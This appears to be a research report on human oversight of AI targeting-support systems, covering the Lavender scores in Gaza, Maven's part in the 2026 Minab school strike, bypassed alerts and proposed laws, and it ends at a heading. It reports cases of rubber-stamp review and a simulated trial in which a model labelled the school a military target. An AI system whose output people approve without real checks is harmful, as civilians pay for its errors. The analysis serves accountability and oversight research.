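In a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, a soldier described a traffic-light system used by a unit in the Israeli military. The unit had to estimate civilian casualties for strikes on about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Software estimated how many people were in a district from the number of phones connected to a nearby mast, then divided that estimate by the district's normal population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the light was green and the case could go to a commander.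 The count missed phones that were switched off and children who had none. For example, if a district normally has 1,000 residents and the software counts 200 people, the result is 20 per cent and the light is green. If the software has missed as many people as it counted, the true figure is 40 per cent, but the commander cannot tell from the colour that the count might be too low.

The earlier civilian research that Markus and colleagues summarise also has mixed results. People want information about uncertainty, but in one study a confidence percentage had little effect on people who already knew the model's overall accuracy. Kahn and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of human-AI collaboration, which found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the output independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. These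 findings support tying each flag to a specific check, but they do not prove that any particular display works for targeting staff.

### Lavender

The most detailed public claims about people reviewing AI output in war concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), a joint investigation with the news site Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for people who shared them. Frequently changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score, as could being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

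People whose scores exceeded a cut-off set by the military became potential targets, and at one point there were 37,000 of them. One officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the system's selections by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. The officer said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", and spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant to confirm that the target was a man.

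If this account is right, the check could catch only one kind of mistake. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably an error. But the officers also described men who shared a militant's name, men who had received a militant's old phone, and police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of Hamas members. All of them would have passed the check. Spending ten minutes on it would not have helped, because a reviewer can't tell from a voice on the phone who used to own it.

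The 10 per cent error rate is also of limited use, because it is an average for one sample and lowering the cut-off adds the people about whom the software is least sure. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 names on a list are right, and that a lower cut-off adds 500 more, of which 300 are right. The overall error rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent, but among the added names it is 40 per cent. An officer who relies on the original test would badly overestimate how reliable those names are. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while using it.

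The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement from June 2024, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It says that a database entry cannot be the sole basis for identifying someone as a target. A trained analyst must make the identification, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The statement does not mention the scores, the 20 seconds or the 10 per cent.

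The later Washington Post investigation, which drew on more than a dozen people, supports parts of both accounts. According to the NZ Herald text, vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours, which contradicts the idea that 20 seconds was normal. But the investigation also confirms that Lavender scored people. At the start of the war, the military reduced the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any confirmation, and one source said the only requirement at times was that the target was male. Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they call the early reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect", but it only partly supports that claim.

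The evidence is weak on every side. Most of the sources are anonymous, and Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, notes that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. The IDF's statement mainly describes its rules, which doesn't show that officers followed them in the first weeks of the war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. It seems fairly likely that checks varied a lot in length and quality between units and over time, and that some were little more than a formality, though nobody outside the military can say how many.

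Automation bias may also be the wrong name for what the officers described. They said the army expected them to treat the system's output almost as an order, and one defended this by arguing that a statistical method was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the excessive trust comes from a decision by senior leaders, not from a bias in the person at the screen. Training that officer to be sceptical would then change very little, and someone with more authority would have to change the procedure.

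### What a real check requires

To catch a mistake, a reviewer needs enough time, independent information, the authority to reject the recommendation, and no penalty for causing a delay. The Patriot crews' experience suggests that the reviewer also needs some skill at the task.

Time is the easiest of these to measure, and a force may have more of it than its staff believe. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 1,850 hours at three minutes each. The NZ Herald article says that about 300 soldiers worked in the Israeli target centre early in the war. Three-minute checks would have added about five and a half hours of work for each of them. Spending an hour on every name would have taken each soldier about 15 eight-hour shifts. These soldiers had other targets to examine, and not all of them were reviewers, but the rough figures suggest that a lack of staff time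 would not have forced the centre to limit checks to 20 seconds.

Reviewers need useful information as well as extra time. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a radiotherapy machine that often stopped with a poorly explained error message and told the operator to "press P to proceed". The messages seldom meant anything, so operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. The operator had the authority to stop but no information showing why it mattered.

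Independent information has to come from outside the system's own inputs, such as a report from someone who has walked past the warehouse. The reviewer should also know which claims came from software and which from people, because otherwise the reviewer can't adjust for the weaknesses of either. According to the NZ Herald text, Israeli analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders received reports that did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew.

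A reviewer has authority to refuse only if a refusal stops the strike or at least reaches someone who can stop it. A formal right to object may not be enough. Former Israeli commanders told the Post that junior analysts could once take their concerns straight to the top, and that the emphasis on technology eroded this culture. Before the attack of 7 October 2023, an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel could not get a meeting with her unit's top commanders in time. She was warning of an enemy attack, but an analyst who thinks a target is mistaken has to raise it through the same chain of command.

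Penalties for delay can be informal. The officer who described the 20-second checks to +972 Magazine said superiors shouted at staff to bring them more targets. If a headquarters counts only approved targets, an analyst who spends an hour discovering that a supposed warehouse is a market gets no credit for that hour. Counting rejected targets as finished work would take little effort and would remove part of that pressure. Analysts would also face less pressure if they could put a fixed site on hold without having to justify the delay to the person waiting for the strike.

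If a Patriot crew delays, an enemy attack may get through, and no change of policy can remove that risk. Meaningful checking therefore has to happen earlier, when commanders decide whether the threat justifies automatic operation and which friendly aircraft will be flying nearby.

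## The Minab school strike and the warnings that did not stop it

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A Patriot crew has seconds to decide, but US planners had known about this fixed site for years. As with the invented warehouse, the military's records described an earlier use of the building, but in Minab an analyst had noticed the change. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, so most of what is publicly known about the planning comes from anonymous officials.

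### From naval base to school

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, but images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. Just Security adds that the watchtowers were gone and that the site had a newly painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* notes a play area visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school had its own website, Air Force Times reports, and stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation.

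In 2019 a US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop its targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

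The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains this database. Each site in it has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, and that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts.

Staff may have trusted the label in the database and not studied the image closely, or not compared it with an earlier one. That seems more likely to be the main explanation than old imagery. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, roughly three years after the fence went up and two years after the play area became visible, so it should still have shown signs of a school. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting,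 told The Intercept (2026) that reliance on outdated imagery was common, but that an image and the first intelligence on a target are "just the start" of the work.

### The strike and the death toll

Accounts differ on the timing of the attack. The provincial governor put it at around 10:45 a.m. A father told The Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. He said he heard two more blasts five or ten seconds later. Just Security describes a slower sequence. In its account, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first impact and telephoned parents, and then a second missile hit that room.

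The interval between impacts matters because of the duty to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Nobody could have recognised the mistake and stopped the next missile within ten seconds, but someone might have done so within several minutes if they were watching the site and could still stop the missile.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The lower ones come from Amnesty International, the monitoring group Airwars (2026) and a UN fact-finding mission, whose findings EconoTimes reported in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A representative of Iran's teachers' unions gave TIME (2026) a higher figure. The highest comes from Iranian state media, quoted in Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

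| Who counted | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | 156 | More than 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars | At least 157 | The vast majority |
| Iranian teachers' unions | About 175 | At least 108 |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. State media give 168 as the number of children killed, so somebody may have mistaken a total for a count of children. The best estimate is probably about 157 deaths, although the organisations that agree on this figure may have used some of the same lists of names.

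### The bypassed alerts

On 7 July, CNN reported that senior military officials had received messages about the target list before the war. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that the messages warned that the intelligence behind the list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets still went onto a strike list shortly before the attack began. The New Arab adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. Two of CNN's sources said commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the school strike.

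This account comes entirely from three unnamed people who spoke to CNN, and Central Command did not respond when The New Arab asked about it. It is plausible, though. In March, months before CNN's report, the legal researcher Bo (2026) wrote in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* that such systems can flag how recent their data are and prompt further verification.

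The published accounts do not establish that the platform was Maven or explain what bypassing an alert involved. An officer might have dismissed a separate notice for each target, or a commander might have waived re-vetting for the whole list in one meeting. If a single decision could clear every alert, the platform offered little more protection than an advisory notice.

Expediency can be a sensible reason, because a force that opens a war wants to hit many sites before the enemy can move people and weapons out of them, and analysts could not update everything in time. But the United States and Israel chose the day, and US planners had worked on possible targets in Iran for decades. Assuming a basic recheck of a fixed site takes half an hour, rechecking the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day would have taken 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. Full vetting would have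 taken much longer, but staff short of time could have started with the oldest entries for sites closest to homes and public buildings.

### Detecting doubt, passing it on and acting on it

Somebody detected the change of use at least once, in 2019. One of CNN's sources also said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes and that the findings never reached the database. The source may have been describing the analyst's note, so this is not clearly a second detection.

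Nobody seems to have noticed anything wrong as the strike approached. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they see an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. But a reviewer who sees only the database label and a single image has little reason to suspect a problem and request the comparison.

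The analyst's discovery never reached the people planning the strike. This could happen without anyone being careless on the day, since the analyst had recorded the change and the planners were using the official database. Vetting, an optional check by the intelligence agencies, might have brought the discovery to the planners' attention. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not publicly known whether that review included vetting.

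Senior officials received the alerts but did not act on them. The alerts concerned the age of the intelligence, and such an alert would apply to the naval base next door as much as to the school. The base's entry was presumably old too, but it was still correct. CNN's reports therefore do not support the claim that commanders knew the building was a school and attacked it anyway. Even if the platform attached an alert to the school's own entry, it would have warned them only that the entry was old.

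A general warning still matters. Suppose a list contains 1,000 old entries and 1 per cent of them are wrong. The risk from any single target looks small enough to accept, but a commander who approves the whole list should expect about ten mistaken strikes. A force identifies the wrong entries by re-vetting the list. At Minab, re-vetting could have turned the alert about old data into a specific warning that this building had its own entrance, a playground and a website, and the doubt rule would then have applied.

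A link between the two databases might have saved the school even if the commanders had bypassed the general alerts, because planners would have had a note about this particular building. Better image recognition would have done little about the lost note, since a person had already made the correct observation.

### The dispute over AI's role

In the first weeks, most officials who spoke to reporters blamed people. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Semafor's Albergotti that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it. They thought the compound had probably been on a target list compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused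 the error.

The Washington Post reported that Maven played a larger part in the campaign, suggesting targets, supplying precise coordinates and ranking the targets by importance while the US was planning its strikes. The Post's sources did not establish that Maven had suggested the school, and a former senior defence official warned against assuming that Maven was involved, because the site was probably on an older list.

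According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review later told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They said some Central Command staff had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes. Civilian-harm specialists, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut, did not assess the site.

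These accounts are mostly compatible. People left a false label in the database, Maven used it in a recommendation, and other people relied on that recommendation. None of the accounts involves an image-recognition model mistaking a school for a barracks. Just Security had warned in March that AI might have "laundered" an old error into the strike package. When a label from before 2016 appears on a ranked list with fresh coordinates, people can mistake it for the result of a new analysis, though its age would be clear in the old database entry.

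Whether staff would have checked the school more carefully without Maven remains in dispute. One reason for doubt is that target data was sometimes outdated before Maven. US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because of an outdated map, and target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. But Bloomberg's sources took part in the review and had probably seen more evidence than the officials who spoke in March, though they may also have had their own reasons to blame the software or its users. Overreliance on Maven seems likely to have contributed to the strike, but its importance is hard to judge without the report itself.

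Official statements do not resolve this. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call at Minab. Bloomberg's account is also consistent with a human having made the final call, since overreliance is a problem only when people make the decision.

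Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that in simulated trials run by the evaluation firm Vals in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target 69 to 72 per cent of the time. Such a result depends heavily on what information the model has. A model that searches the web may find the school's website, while one that has only the old database entry cannot check it against another source. Albergotti's argument is really for using more sources, which people could also have done.

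### The unpublished inquiry

Within a week of the strike, the US military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that US forces were responsible. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation and planned to interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted the findings to the command in April. In May, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

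By early July, Central Command had not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Officials disagree about why. One of Cohen's sources said that this review and the investigation could have run at the same time, and that the Pentagon was "in damage control". A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

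Central Command also allowed only a handful of officers to read the investigators' interviews while strikes on Iran continued. Most of the people choosing targets therefore could not read their colleagues' accounts of the mistake, though these would clearly have been useful to them.

In July, Democratic senators demanded that the Pentagon release the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the report.

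The closest thing to an official admission is Cooper's testimony that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. President Trump at first suggested that Iran might have been responsible. In July he told Fox News "it is possible" that old intelligence or a US mistake had led to the strike, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

### The legal analysis and the later reports

Just Security's analysis of 26 March found that an attack on a working school breaches the principle of distinction on its face, although the United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful is enough. The failure to verify the target was a separate breach. The site was fixed, US forces could easily observe it, and the information they needed was public.

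Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. The United States has not joined the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, under which the war crime of attacking a civilian object requires intent and knowledge. A mistake based on old records falls well short of that standard if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. Just Security also doubted that command responsibility would apply without evidence that commanders had been specifically warned of the misclassification, and considered a court-martial for dereliction of duty more realistic. That offence requires that a person had a duty, was aware of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but it does not require intent to hit a school.

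CNN's July reports strengthen the case that US forces failed to take feasible precautions. A force that has received a warning to re-vet its intelligence can't easily argue that it had no reason to check. The reports would also help a prosecutor prove dereliction, because such a warning is evidence that its recipient knew the intelligence needed checking. The prosecutor would still need to show who received the warning and who decided to go ahead. The charge applies only to uniformed service members, not to civilian officials or analysts.

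The reports make less difference to command responsibility, since a warning about the whole list is not a specific warning about the school. But Just Security may have set the bar too high by asking whether a commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. The Rome Statute applies the conscious-disregard standard to civilian superiors. For military commanders, it is enough that they "should have known", and the alerts would matter more under that test. Still, command responsibility holds commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes, so if no subordinate had the required intent, there may be no crime for which the commander is liable.

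Other lawyers would accept less than certain knowledge. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* describes serious violations as war crimes if people commit them deliberately or recklessly. Bo argues that gross failures to verify a target can serve as evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, and found the failures at Minab so apparent that it would be difficult to deny that those responsible at least consciously accepted the risk. That conclusion went rather far on the evidence available in March, when an ordinary oversight could still explain the mistake. If commanders did set aside warnings to save time, the argument for recklessness is considerably stronger, but it would still have to account for the known risk applying only to an unidentified share of a long list.

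The UN mission went further and concluded that there were reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime, because US forces had directed an attack at a civilian building. Reasonable grounds are a much lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need. The Pentagon holds the evidence most likely to settle the question: the wording of the alerts, the number of targets they covered, and the record of who bypassed them.

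### Changes to Maven since the strike

By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the platform. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes the main ones. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source intelligence on civilian activity near targets and tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

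The open-source data would probably have helped most at Minab. The school had a website and, according to Reuters, appeared in Iranian business listings, either of which conflicts with a label for a naval facility. A flag about this specific building would have been harder to dismiss than a general alert about old intelligence. The method will work less well for a village school or a new clinic with no online presence. An enemy can also create a fake website for a depot, so the system should send the flag to an analyst to check rather than change the label automatically.

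Another approach is stricter refreshing, which requires a new look at a planned target even when nobody suspects a mistake. It will catch errors only if the reviewer checks what the building is now. The staff who reviewed the school before the war evidently did not do this, or did not record their findings where planners would see them.

Maven cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases. If it flags a school that the official database lists as a naval facility, an analyst can keep the building off that day's strike list, but the false entry stays until the responsible agency changes it. The agency may be slow to do so because its staff still enter much of the data by hand. Until then, another headquarters using the same database may receive the old label, possibly through software without the new checks. Maven also cannot compare the official entry with a note it never receives.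 According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. No public account confirms that the changes have connected the tool that held the 2019 note.

Commanders can also ignore the new flags. Central Command could require a named officer to record a reason for overriding each flag, and could forbid clearing a whole list at once. The published descriptions of the changes mention neither rule. Some defence officials and outside experts still fear that wrong or outdated intelligence will lead to deadly mistakes, and the Pentagon has released no test results showing how many such errors the new version of Maven catches.

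## Laws and policies on human judgement in targeting

Maven can now flag a school that an old record lists as a naval facility, but rules outside the software determine whether an officer must act on the flag. The treaty duties to verify targets and to treat doubtful buildings as civilian apply however a force plans its attacks, but they do not mention software. Most newer rules and negotiations concern weapons that choose their own targets, not software that recommends targets to people. For a case like the warehouse, a useful rule would have to cover decision-support systems, require them to show their uncertainty, and require someone to act on a flag before the strike.

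### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first published in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has never had a clear definition.

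The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may contain software that finds possible targets, points them out to the operator and ranks them, so the directive covers some decision support. It does not cover a platform that produces a target list at a headquarters. If Maven lists the warehouse and an aircrew drops an ordinary bomb on the coordinates, the directive does not cover the listing, which is the step most likely to contain the mistake.

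The directive includes something close to an escalation rule for autonomous weapons. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area or other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The Pentagon has not applied this principle to software that proposes targets.

The directive is a policy, not a law, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told the armed services committees of Congress that federal law does not clearly require human control over AI-enabled weapons. A defense secretary can therefore weaken the directive's human-judgement requirement without a vote in Congress. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 "apparently removed" the requirement. The memo does not seem to have repealed the directive,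 because on 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it. A new version could extend to decision support, drop the human-judgement requirement, or both.

Defense Secretary Hegseth also instructed the department on 9 January to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, arguing that current models are too unreliable for weapons that operate without human involvement, and that mass domestic surveillance threatens civil liberties. The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations. Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation on 27 February. OpenAI soon accepted the new terms, and the Pentagon began phasing out Anthropic's models. Little would have changed for the warehouse whichever side won the dispute, because people approve the strikes that Maven helps to plan, and Anthropic's limits did not stop Maven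 from using Claude.

### International declarations and talks

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a 2023 US initiative that more than 50 states have endorsed. It applies to military AI in general, including decision support. Endorsing states agree that they should train users to understand a system's limits and to guard against automation bias, and that they should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it has no rule about showing uncertainty in individual cases, so a state could follow all of it and still give its commanders a target list that does not mark uncertain cases.

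A group of government experts in Geneva is discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The group's draft text combines prohibitions with regulations. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, welcomes this structure and the draft's emphasis on the role of humans. Because the talks concern autonomous weapons, any resulting rule would not normally apply to a target list that people review.

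The disarmament group Article 36 urged states to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons at the convention's 2026 Review Conference. It also wants them to consider AI-led targeting systems separately. It argues that the pattern so far has been more attacks "with scant human evaluation", and that this should outweigh hypothetical benefits to civilians. It is reasonable to give more weight to real conflicts, but a count of attacks cannot show how many civilians would have died if the same forces had fought without AI.

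In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect views on its risks and opportunities. States then held informal exchanges in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those exchanges, begins with the use of AI to decide whom to target and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. The General Assembly's work therefore covers decision support, but neither the resolution nor the exchanges require an armed force to show or investigate a doubt.

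Blanchard and Bruun explain why rules for autonomous weapons don't suit decision-support software well. An autonomous weapon operates only while forces are carrying out a mission, whereas decision-support software can influence several earlier phases. The legal worry about the weapon is whether its users can foresee and control its effects, while the worry about decision support is that people will rely too heavily on its output when they make legal assessments. A rule that an operator must be able to switch a system off helps with the first problem but does little for the second. For example, an officer who can switch Maven off still needs to know that the warehouse entry is eight years old.

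Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for states: add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for it, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these, and that the choice will depend on political appetite. They recommend that states at least consider a separate process and use what they have learned about human oversight of weapons. Adding decision support to the weapons talks, which are already difficult, could slow them down, but a new process would have to build support from the beginning. A separate process seems better for handling doubt, because negotiators could then concentrate on what reviewers see and how much time they have, which matter less for a weapon that acts without a reviewer.

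### The ICRC's recommendations

The annex to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the Military* contains the most detailed international guidance on decision support, with 16 preliminary recommendations for developers and armed forces.

The ICRC asks for interfaces that do not overwhelm users and that let them challenge an output. Users should be able to see how the inputs led to the output, how much weight the system gave each dataset, and how current the data are. In the warehouse case, the officer would see how old the entry is. The ICRC does not explicitly ask for confidence scores, which is probably sensible, since a score can be high for an outdated record. It also wants developers to record the limits of their testing and tell users about them, for example if they have tested a system only in simulations.

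The ICRC asks armed forces to decide first whether to use such a system at all for a given task. If they do, they must not base a legal assessment solely on its output, and they need to cross-check that output against all other reasonably available intelligence. The cross-check applies to every target, so it also protects against mistakes that go unflagged. The ICRC also recommends "tactical patience", which can mean slowing down at certain points to leave time for deliberation. Armed forces should have a process for suspending a system if they find a problem with its reliability, safety or legal compliance, and for keeping it suspended until developers have modified and re-tested it.

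If a cross-check leaves two sources in conflict, the recommendations do not specify who should decide or whether the strike must wait for that decision. At Minab, an alert about old intelligence reached senior officers, so displaying the data's age would not have been enough without a duty to investigate.

### Cuts to civilian-protection offices

A duty to investigate requires qualified staff, and the Pentagon has lost many of its specialists in civilian harm since early 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* cites an unnamed official who said that the administration wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains forces and develops doctrine, but that Congress would first have to change the law requiring it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) finds that the policies remain "intact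 on paper" while the resources have drastically diminished. An analyst who suspects that the warehouse is a market may therefore have to send the case to an office with few people to examine it.

David Deptula, the retired general who criticised the casualty limit of zero, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be useful in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be very different. But the Pentagon says its civilian-harm plan can be scaled up to a large war. Deptula's objection is stronger for mobile targets than for fixed sites, which specialists can check before a war starts.

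### Bills in Congress

Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on AI targeting on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions decision-support systems and the erosion of human control over life-and-death decisions. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and nobody on the witness list represented the Pentagon or its contractors. The commission cannot write defence legislation, so the bills matter more than the hearing.

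According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy, already requires a senior committee on advanced AI and a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. These measures concern the models in general, so a model could pass its assessment and still summarise the warehouse file without mentioning the date.

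The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, is the proposal closest to an escalation rule. It would cover AI that recommends targets for lethal operations. The Pentagon could not deploy such a system without written approval from an official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Each system would also need an identified person, or chain of people, accountable for decisions. Those people would need the practical ability to pause or override the system, and procedures for "elevating uncertainty" and anomalous outputs for further human review.

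The bill does not define how much uncertainty should trigger a review, who should carry it out, or whether a strike must wait for the result. The Pentagon could therefore comply with a procedure that nobody has time to use. The bill requires review procedures only "as appropriate to the application". Decision-makers would get the information behind a significant output only as far as technically feasible, which could exempt the most opaque models.

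Congress can also act through the next annual defence bill. The Senate committee's version covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. It would require that commanders and operators be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, and staff would be trained to question the system's outputs. Systems would record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would maintain a repository of failures and near misses.

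The House Armed Services Committee's version of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions on the use of force. This includes target development and weaponeering, so the directive would apply long before anyone ordered a strike. However, the bill leaves the Pentagon to write the requirements for oversight, auditability and human involvement.

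In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute think tank calls this a "big change". He argues that a team of human planners with different expertise has built-in checks, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its plan. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight by Congress but worries that lawmakers will be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improves. Bender's concern is a good reason not to write accuracy figures into a law, but it does not apply to a rule that officers must record why they overrode a flag, which would still make sense with better software.

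On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the two chambers' versions. Negotiators can change or drop provisions that only one chamber supported, so neither version is a reliable guide to the final law.

| Instrument | Status | Covers decision support? | Must it show uncertainty? | Must anyone act on a flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Pentagon policy, rewrite ordered | Only as part of a weapon | Not for target lists | Not for target lists |
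| Political Declaration | Non-binding | Yes | No | No |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Draft | Not normally | Not for target lists | Not for target lists |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239 | Non-binding | Yes | No | No |
| ICRC recommendations | Non-binding | Yes | Age and weighting of data | Users cross-check every output |
| Gillibrand bill | Proposed | Yes | Basis of major outputs, if feasible | Procedures for further review |
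| Senate defence bill | Committee version | Yes, for targeting | Records and monitoring data | People must be able to intervene |
| House defence bill | Passed by the House | Yes | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon |

Just Security identifies further gaps in the bills that senators introduced before the committee wrote its version. The bills focus on the final decision to use force, although software may have introduced a mistake much earlier. They do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs, or address the pace of AI-enabled campaigns. They also do not systematically require the Pentagon to assess a system's effects on civilians before deploying it.

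### A civilian stop rule

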